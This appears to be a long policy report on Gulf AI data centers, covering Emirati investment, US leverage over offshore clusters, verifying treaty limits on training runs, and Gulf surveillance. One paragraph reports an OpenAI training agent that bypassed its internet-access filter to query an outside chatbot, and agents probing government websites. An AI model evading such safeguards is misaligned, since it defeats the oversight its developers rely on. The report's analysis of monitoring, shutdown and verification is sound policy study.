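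Anthropic probably had plenty of other willing investors. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, helped lead another Anthropic round in 2026 and announced 18 significant investors besides the six co-leaders. MGX was one of the 18. The stock market listing further widens Anthropic's choice of investors. Gulf funds would gain leverage if other investors lost their enthusiasm for AI while the companies' computing bills kept growing.

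Gulf investment has not stopped Amodei from voicing concern so far. Four months after Qatar invested, he published his footnote urging caution about very large data centers in countries with weaker institutions. The footnote was mild, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company's investors influenced its tone.

### The World Liberty purchase

The $500 million purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, has caused more suspicion in Washington than any other Emirati investment. Trump's son Eric signed the agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before his father's second inauguration. Sheikh Tahnoun backed the buyer, Aryam Investment 1. The Wall Street Journal found that $187 million went to Trump family companies up front (Jaramillo 2026, *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*). At least $31 million went to companies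 belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Two senior officers of companies that Sheikh Tahnoun backs joined World Liberty's board.

Critics point to the timing. The Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoun was pressing Washington for AI chips. The Abu Dhabi campus agreement came four months after the sale, and approval of G42's first large chip purchase came ten months after it. Trump's companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty in 2025, which they shared with family members, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

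World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any connection with chip policy "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the sale. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust, that Witkoff has sold his stake, and that there is no conflict of interest.

The public evidence does not prove an exchange. If the World Liberty purchase had secured favorable treatment for the UAE, the country should have received better terms than its neighbors. But in November 2025, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received identical allotments, although Saudi Arabia had made no comparable purchase. The UAE pulled ahead in July 2026, but its support against Iran could explain this too. The comparison is also imperfect because Democrats allege that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, profited from Middle Eastern states while holding a government role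 in the region.

An investor who puts $500 million into a president's family business can reasonably hope for goodwill without an explicit bargain, and the president would know who had paid. The denials concern a deal between the two sides, and such goodwill is harder to prove or disprove than a deal.

American courts may consider whether the Emirati investment was constitutional even if no one traded shares for chips. A shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value), sued in October 2026, alleging that the investment violated the Constitution's ban on federal officials accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. That ban does not require proof that the official did anything in return. But Trump was not yet president when his son signed the agreement, and the plaintiff sued on behalf of Circle, which says it did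 not initiate or authorize the case.

Congress is likely to examine the purchase next. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027 (Singh 2026, *A Third Impeachment?*), and Gioino (2026), in *'Lawyer up'*, expects them to subpoena World Liberty first. Until now, House Democrats could only ask the Treasury to investigate.

On November 18 Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 notices telling people to preserve records. The notices to Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump cover their stakes in World Liberty, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026). House Oversight Democrats (2026) raised concerns in the letter to Donald Trump Jr. about payments to the family "in exchange for government action", but did not mention the UAE or chips. The White House counsel had already warned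 Garcia that such investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality", according to TPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026). Legal experts broadly rejected the claim.

In August the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave World Liberty preliminary approval to set up a trust bank, as IBTimes UK's *Trump-Linked WLFI Crypto Token Plunges 70%* (2026) reported. The company's token then collapsed in late November, part of a slump that cut about $650 million from the paper value of the Trump family's crypto holdings, according to The Straits Times' *The Trump family’s crypto empire just took a $650m hit*.

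On December 1 the comptroller, Jonathan Gould, told a House hearing that his office would look into the issuer of World Liberty's stablecoin, a coin that had briefly fallen below its fixed price. When a Democrat challenged him about the 49 percent Emirati stake, he replied that American law lets foreigners own banks. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation of World Liberty and for regulators to revoke the charter, according to Financial Watch's *World Liberty Financial Faces Warren Call to Revoke Charter* (2026). As of early December, no regulator had announced an inquiry into whether the Emirati stake affected chip policy.

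### What Washington can withhold

Supporters of the deals reply that the Gulf states need Washington more than Washington needs them, most clearly for new chips. Without new chips, the Gulf's share of the world's compute would fall by 85 percent in two years at the present rate of growth. But the chips already there would keep running, so a Gulf government could hold out for months. If a host closed a site, the tenant would be hurt at once, but the harm would shrink as it found replacements. Washington therefore has the advantage in a long dispute and much less of one in a short crisis.

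OpenAI could also stop serving its models from the site. Military protection may matter most. In October 2025 Trump promised by executive order to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, and Iran's strikes have since shown Gulf rulers how much they need American air defenses. A later president could withdraw that order.

Carrying out these threats would also hurt the United States. Cutting off G42 would hurt OpenAI and Oracle, and American forces rely on bases in Qatar and the UAE. American officials also have different priorities. BIS staff might favor strict conditions that a president who values Emirati investment would rather drop, so the UAE may need to persuade only the White House.

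### What would show who yields

Past disputes offer mixed evidence of Gulf leverage. G42 gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips, but the UAE kept its Chinese 5G equipment even with F-35 jets at stake. In July 2026, BIS removed the limit on G42's chips, citing, among other reasons, an investment promise the UAE had first made a year earlier.

The best test of leverage is whether one side makes a major concession it had resisted. If BIS extends G42's approval in April 2027 without a change of ownership, an application or new conditions, Washington will have dropped its demand. If Abu Dhabi sells a majority of G42 to an American company, it will have given up control of the company at the center of its AI plans.

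Smaller concessions may appear in public filings. Lobbyists must report by April 20 which issues they worked on in the first quarter of 2027, and their reports may show whether OpenAI, Oracle or G42 paid for lobbying on the UAE rule just before the deadline. Large investment managers report their American-listed shares every quarter, and the filings due in mid-February may show some Gulf holdings in Anthropic.

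The most useful records on World Liberty would be any messages about chips between the Emirati buyers and American officials, and the advice BIS staff gave before the May 2025 agreement. If the White House overruled staff objections without giving a strategic reason, the suspicion of a trade would be much stronger. It would be weaker if the records showed that officials had settled on the policy for the whole Gulf and applied it to Saudi Arabia on the same terms.

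## Could the US government control an offshore cluster in a crisis?

The US government's control over future chip supplies helps it in a dispute that lasts months, but not in a crisis that requires action within hours. Suppose officials conclude that a model in training has become dangerous, or that someone is about to steal a finished one. Their chances of stopping the run or securing the weights in time depend on whether the cluster is in Texas, in Abu Dhabi under an American operator, or in Abu Dhabi under G42.

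### Stopping a run and securing weights

A frontier training run takes months, so a delay of a day or two usually matters little. Stargate UAE's first phase would need about 70 days to repeat Grok 4's training, so a three-day dispute over an order to stop would let it finish only another 4 percent of the run. Delay matters more if the model is already doing harm, for instance by breaking into other computers during training. Officials would have much less time to stop someone from copying the model's weights, because a person with access to the machines and a fast connection could copy 2 terabytes in under three minutes.

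Stopping a training run is technically easy, since an engineer only has to cancel the job. But developers regularly save copies of the half-trained weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume the run after a hardware failure. Anyone who has the latest checkpoint and the training software can resume it on another cluster. To stop the run for good, the US government would therefore also have to take control of the checkpoints, including backups in other buildings.

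On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI controlled the machines and made the decision itself, yet it may have taken as long as five days to go from stopping one run to announcing the wider pause. A government that ordered such a pause would depend on the company's engineers to find every affected job.

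### The June order to Anthropic

The US government has already forced one rapid shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

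Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had reportedly shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was minor and that rival models could do the same things, but it obeyed the letter. If Sacks is right, the company refused a request but complied with a legal order within an evening.

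Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell a company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to a running model before, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

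On June 26 Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison 2026). Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 because he dates its return to June 30. In exchange for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organizations.

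The legal basis was shaky. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and people who query Fable 5 never see its weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

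Commerce would have a better case over weights stored in Abu Dhabi. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But the June letter governed who could use two finished models and did not order anyone to stop training. Export law also offers no obvious way to stop American citizens from training a model in the United States.

### The same order at three sites

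| | Texas, American operator | Abu Dhabi, American operator | Abu Dhabi, G42 as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The company | The company's American headquarters | G42, and in practice the Emirati government |
| Main legal tools | Defense Production Act; court orders | Export controls on weights and chips | Export controls on chips; sanctions |
| Who could refuse | The company, until a court decides | The company; the host could also obstruct it | G42 and the Emirati government |
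| Who controls the building | An American owner, subject to American police | An Emirati company, subject to Emirati police | G42, subject to Emirati police |

The US government has the best means of enforcement over a cluster in Texas, but few laws it could use to halt a training run. No federal statute was written for that purpose. The Commerce Department could bar the developer's foreign employees from working on the model, as it did in June. That would remove many of the researchers, but the Americans could continue.

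The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the most likely alternative. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Officials could argue that the allocation power lets them assign the cluster's chips to other work, which would stop the run. Presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A judge might also doubt that a law for obtaining goods allows the government to forbid an activity.

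Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Congress had extended the act through September 2026, so officials can use it after that only if Congress has renewed it.

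These doubts might not matter at first. Refusing a Defense Production Act order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. If the company refused, the government could seek a court order, and federal agents could enforce it without facing a rival authority at the site.

International law allows a government to regulate its own companies abroad, so if an American company operated a cluster in Abu Dhabi, Washington could order its US headquarters to cancel a job running there. Engineers at headquarters could do this without entering the building or asking the Emirati government. At Stargate UAE, however, the chips and the building probably belong to G42 and its data center company, and the American staff on site are subject to Emirati law.

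If the UAE wanted the run to continue, its officials could cut the site's outside connection before the command arrived, or keep the American staff away from the machines. Emirati engineers would then have to manage a complicated training run without the people who designed it. They might succeed for a while, but the first serious failure would probably end the run.

A host government could copy the weights more easily. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and keep the keys in the United States, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Newer Nvidia chips can protect data even while processing it, which would slow down a thief, but a government that held the machines would have plenty of time to try to break that protection.

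The developer could improve its odds of stopping the cluster in a crisis by programming it to shut down unless an American server authorized it to continue every hour. Cutting the connection would then stop the run and erase the decrypted weights from the chips' memory. But a damaged undersea cable would also cut off paying customers.

The host country can also make it easier to shut down a cluster. If Abu Dhabi agreed with Washington but the American company hesitated, G42 could turn off the power.

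Suppose G42 operates a cluster in Abu Dhabi and is training its own model there. G42 is not an American company, so Washington's legal claim rests mainly on the American chips, which remain subject to export rules after the sale. The rules on dangerous end uses, which Commerce also drew on for the June letter, still bind G42. BIS could use them to block further shipments the same day, but that would not affect the chips already running.

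The president could also declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which would let the Treasury freeze G42's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. This would hurt G42 severely over weeks, because it relies on American suppliers and partners, but it would also cut OpenAI off from the company that houses its Abu Dhabi cluster. The act exempts "informational materials" from such controls. G42's American customers could use that exemption to challenge the order in court, but hardly in the first hours of a crisis.

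In practice, a US official would call Sheikh Tahnoun. That might work faster than any legal order, since he controls G42 and could have a training run stopped without consulting a court or an independent board, but he could also refuse. If US officials feared that the Emirati government itself would misuse the model, the call would only warn it. The US government would also have no claim to the weights of a model that G42 had trained itself.

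BIS's condition that G42 become a US company by April 2027 would matter in a crisis. G42 would then have to obey US orders wherever it operated, and its executives could face US courts, though Emirati police would still have authority over its buildings in Abu Dhabi.

### How many foreign data centers have an American operator

Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned computing projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 48 percent of them by value, and 56 percent of those described as AI-related. The researchers started from a separate estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, then added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. By this calculation, the US government has a legal claim on about 76 percent of the world's capacity.

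The researchers call the figure a rough first estimate. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and there is little public information on Chinese projects, which could make the American share look too large. However, the American share of the value was about 75 percent among projects with a known operator.

Their definition of an operator, which includes any company that either runs the data center or provides cloud services there, matters more in a crisis. Stargate UAE would count as American-operated, even though a G42 company is developing the building. Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Of the 76 percent, 54 points are in places where American police can enforce an order. The other 22 points are in places where Washington can contact an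 American company but another government controls the territory.

### The November rule on remote access

BIS claimed authority over foreign operators too in its November 16 rule on renting American chips to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it covers anyone who holds the chips, including a data center that had no part in importing them, and does not exempt American-run sites.

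BIS regulates chips that are already installed by treating a change in their use as a new transfer. If a data center in Abu Dhabi started renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company, it would need a license even though no chip had moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The restriction also applies to using the computing power to train models for such companies. Data centers that already rent out more than the permitted amount have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already banned this business, an interpretation that will probably surprise many of the companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

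In a crisis, the rule would help only if the dangerous training run belonged to a Chinese customer. It gave BIS no power to stop G42 or OpenAI from training its own model in Abu Dhabi. The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its ban on training the most advanced models outside partner countries without permission.

By the same reasoning, if renting chips to a new customer counts as a transfer, so might starting a training run above a certain size, and BIS could then require a license for it. Its legal authority to do so would be uncertain, given its earlier view of cloud computing. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law.

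### American technology against Emirati police

Some supporters of the Gulf sites argue that the United States will keep control because it supplies the chips, the software updates and the operators. These forms of control work at very different speeds. Withholding new chips takes years to have an effect, which makes it a tool for peacetime bargaining. Withholding updates would make a cluster less secure and less reliable over months, but the installed software would keep running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it has no way to switch off its chips remotely. Only American operators could act within hours, and a site that G42 runs itself has no American operators.

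The US government could probably stop a training run at an American-operated site abroad, although opponents object that whoever has police on site decides what happens in the first hours. An engineer in California could do it in minutes, while officials in Abu Dhabi would first have to learn of the order, decide to resist it and reach the right equipment. Washington would very likely succeed if it surprised them.

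The objection is much stronger when Washington wants to keep weights away from the host government. The host could choose when to act and send in technicians along with the police. Even after a successful remote shutdown, American officials could not be sure that every copy of the weights in the building was gone unless the UAE let them in.

Using this power also makes it harder to use again. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. Gulf governments that saw Anthropic's models shut off have reason to ask for locally held encryption keys, local staff with full access, and their own models. Each would weaken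 Washington's control of the site in the next crisis.

### Seizing the site

The UAE could take over the buildings and machines under its own law. The US government could respond with sanctions, and the companies could claim compensation, but if anyone copied the weights, both would come long afterward.

The US government would struggle to seize an offshore cluster. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so officials would need a statute or a court order to seize even a cluster in Texas. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only where the United States has jurisdiction, which excludes chips that G42 owns in Abu Dhabi.

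Sending American agents or troops into the building without Emirati permission would mean using force against a country that hosts American forces, which no president would lightly do over a training run. Even with permission, the hardware could not be removed quickly, since the first phase alone has about 1,400 server racks. The quickest way to secure the weights would be to erase the copies in Abu Dhabi and rely on those the developer keeps in the United States.

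## Would Gulf clusters make an international AI agreement harder to verify?

Erasing weights in Abu Dhabi would be one government's response to a crisis already under way. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits beforehand, so that nobody starts a dangerous training run. The United States and China have no such agreement and are not known to be negotiating one. But the Gulf sites should run for many years, and any later agreement would depend partly on who owns and operates them and who may enter.

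### What an agreement might limit

Most proposals for an international AI agreement limit the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals. Four would ban training above a threshold, which is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two. Those last two would also cap the speed of any cluster, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with a peak of about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, would exceed both caps.

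The strictest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Stargate UAE could keep serving existing models under the treaty, with inspectors on site.

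An agreement could also restrict certain kinds of AI work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by RAND researchers, give the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. MIRI would go further and ban some research into better training methods, a ban that would be hard to verify anywhere. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Building gigawatt sites in the Gulf would therefore make little difference to verifying a rule about work on that scale.

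### How inspectors would check it

Inspectors would have to find every large cluster, and then establish what each one was doing.

Analysts recognize data centers from space mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. They conclude that governments could find most clusters of 10,000 H100s if nobody was hiding them, but could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open study, and spy agencies may do better.

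Counting chips is the other way to find hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for inspectors to learn what a site they already know about is doing. The chips' own security features could log their work, devices on the network cables could record the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage.

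Inspectors would use the power readings to check the operator's account of what its chips did. The operator would declare every job it ran, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on a small cluster that both sides trust, to confirm that each sampled job produced the reported output and used the claimed amount of computation. They would then add up the computation in all the declared jobs and compare the total with the amount implied by the readings, since a gap would mean undeclared work.

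The difficulty is measuring computation precisely enough. Stargate UAE's first phase could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a 5 percent measurement error could hide 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 13 secret training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Power readings might be enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but would not reveal breaches of a much lower one. Network records would help, because pretraining causes far more traffic between chips than serving customers does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of how its owner used the chips.

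Very little of the verification technology is ready to install. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chips and proofs of what a developer trained, are still at the research stage. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

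### A day and a half

Inspectors at a large site would also have very little time to catch a banned run. The table shows how long a run of each banned size would take, assuming the chips work at a third of their peak speed, as in the earlier estimate of 70 days for Grok 4.

| Size of run | Stargate UAE, first phase | Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | Hidden site with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 hours | 25 minutes | 3.5 days |
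| 10^25 FLOP | 33 hours | 4 hours | 5 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.5 months | 17 days | 9.5 years |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right of any arms treaty. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected government may not refuse. But that government gets at least 12 hours' notice and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them into the site. In those five days, going by the middle row of the table, the first phase could finish three runs of 10^25 FLOP. Scher adds that no country has ever used the right.

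The inspectors might still prove the breach from logs and interviews, but by then the weights would exist, and someone could have carried away a copy on a few hard drives. A limit of 10^25 therefore needs permanent monitoring, with instruments in the data halls and inspectors living nearby. Scher cites the precedent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

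A limit of 10^27 operations would be much easier to verify. A run of that size would occupy the first phase for months, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could not finish one in any useful time. However, training methods improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models. This would push negotiators toward lower limits and shorter warning times.

### What a third country makes harder

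These technical problems would exist even if every cluster were in Texas or China. Building in the Gulf adds legal and sovereignty problems. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave these out, but think they may get in the way before the technical ones do.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could not oblige the UAE to admit inspectors. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Some of the American missiles were in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and in the same week Washington signed a separate agreement with those five governments that let Soviet inspectors visit the bases. Host countries can therefore agree to inspections quickly. But the United States owned the missiles and could have taken them home if a host had refused. It could not do that with chips that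 belong to G42.

A host whose consent is essential can also ask for something in return, such as more chips or security guarantees. MIRI's draft treaty might encourage this. It starts with an Executive Council of the United States and China, and MIRI expects the council to admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". A Gulf state with 2 percent of the world's compute could argue that building the sites the council had to monitor qualified it for a seat.

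The worse possibility is that a host stays outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. A cluster with 2 million H100 equivalents in a country that had not signed could shorten that time. American companies there would still have to obey American law, but G42 would not, unless it had become an American company by then. A shortage of experienced engineers would slow G42 more than the treaty would.

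Responsibility for a Gulf cluster is also split among several parties, such as G42, OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE. Richardson and colleagues note that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' home countries may all claim authority over the same data center. If inspectors found an undeclared training run, each party could blame another. A treaty could settle this by making the host government responsible for the building, the electricity and the number of chips, and the operator's government for the computing jobs run there.

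The split between the Emirati power company and OpenAI could help inspectors who had access to both. They could compare the power company's records with OpenAI's job logs, and a cheat would need accomplices in both organizations. According to Baker and colleagues, whether whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. People at an Emirati site would take a greater risk by speaking up, because the government can expel foreign workers and they would have no independent court to turn to. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

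If Chinese inspectors could visit OpenAI's site at Abilene but not its cluster in Abu Dhabi, Beijing would have reason to wonder what OpenAI had moved there, even if it had moved nothing. Washington has the same worry about China. Its November 16 rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it. Each government would therefore want the other's foreign sites included, which is a reason to expect negotiators to cover third countries.

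### What a third country might make easier

Gulf sites are easy to find. The first phase of Stargate UAE will draw 20 times the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data center, and Epoch AI already tracks its construction by satellite. A hidden cluster is a greater risk in the United States and China, which have far more buildings and chips to hide one among.

Chips are also easier to count in the Gulf because none of the advanced ones are made there. They have all come through a short chain of suppliers. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty that relies on this supply chain. Every advanced chip would have a unique number in an international registry, auditors would randomly check that chips were where the registry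 listed them, and only countries that passed inspection by a new international agency could import more. He notes that each item of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

That threat would work better on Abu Dhabi than on Beijing, which can buy from Huawei instead. But Washington no longer licenses and counts every chip that goes to the Gulf, because approved recipients in the UAE don't need a license. Nvidia and its distributors presumably know what they shipped, so a registry could start from their sales records. BIS could also require G42 to report its chips as a condition of extending its approval in April 2027.

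Supporters of a Gulf role in verification could argue that a host on good terms with both the United States and China could admit inspectors whom neither would allow at home. The UAE once looked suited to this role, but it has since cut its AI ties with China and backed the American campaign against Iran, a partner of Beijing. Chavez expected American licenses for the UAE to ban Chinese staff, while an agreement with China might require Chinese inspectors to work in the same facilities. The steps that reassured Washington have made the UAE less credible to Beijing as a neutral host. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which have made fewer such promises to Washington, might do somewhat better.

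A neutral host would not need a frontier cluster, though. Rerunning declared jobs requires a small trusted cluster that both sides can guard, and a Gulf state could offer a building for one. This would be useful, but it is not a reason to build 5 GW of computing capacity next to it.

On balance, building clusters in the Gulf would make an agreement harder to negotiate but probably no harder to monitor once the host had agreed. The best time for Washington to get the host's consent to future international inspections is before the chips arrive, by writing it into the export deals. Neither the published UAE rule nor the Qatar announcement includes such consent.

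### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and China have so far discussed much less than a limit on training. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal did not include chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks as the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

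Within a week, the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House promised to hold the next exchange "by November" and Beijing promised to hold it in November. Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

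Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that safeguards "at least on a minimum basis" would be positive, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). As of early December, no public report described a separate session of the dialogue in November. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in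 Miami later in December.

Experts interviewed by VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way to report incidents and nothing close to joint rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. So although the Gulf sites complicate an international agreement, no country is currently close to signing one.

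The researchers' plans also rarely address host countries. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 kinds, none of which deals specifically with chips that one country's company runs in another. Belfield's scheme would cover the Gulf states, but as chip importers, on the same terms as other importers. The 1987 missile treaty dealt with host countries more directly, defining "basing countries" and providing for inspections there.

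Even the modest incident channel will have to account for host countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Suppose an AI agent running on G42's chips in Abu Dhabi broke into a Chinese hospital's network. OpenAI might know first, the UAE would have authority over the data center, and China would expect a call from Washington. Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese text from September covers that case.

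## Surveillance, censorship and whose values AI systems carry

People in the Gulf states risk having their own governments use AI to watch them and decide what chatbots may tell them. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not address this risk because it would deal with harm that crosses borders. Emirati and Saudi authorities were tracking residents and jailing critics years before anyone planned the new data centers, so the case against the sites depends on how much they would add to this surveillance and repression.

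### Cameras and spyware

Abu Dhabi's police use a camera network called Falcon Eye. The UAE government describes it mostly as a way to catch traffic offenses and alert officers to incidents across the city, the airport and the main islands. An early Khaleej Times article said it would also monitor "human assemblies in non-dedicated areas", which presumably means unauthorized gatherings. Middle East Eye's *Falcon Eye*, published before the UAE and Israel established relations in 2020, quoted an unnamed source who said that an Israeli-owned company had set up the system. The source also said that it followed every person from leaving home to returning, but one anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large claim.

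Dubai's Oyoon system (Arabic for "eyes") compares people's faces with a database of photographs and can follow them through the city. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), Dubai's ruler has boasted of more than 300,000 cameras there, in pursuit of "zero crime". The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the cameras helped the police arrest 319 wanted suspects in 2018.

Emirati agencies have also hacked phones to read private messages. BuzzFeed News reported that they had done this to hundreds of dissidents, journalists and suspected criminals. A Human Rights Watch report, republished in Eurasia Review's *UAE*, found that they used Israeli and European spyware and had help from former American intelligence officials. In May 2018, a court sentenced the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, based partly on his private emails and WhatsApp conversations.

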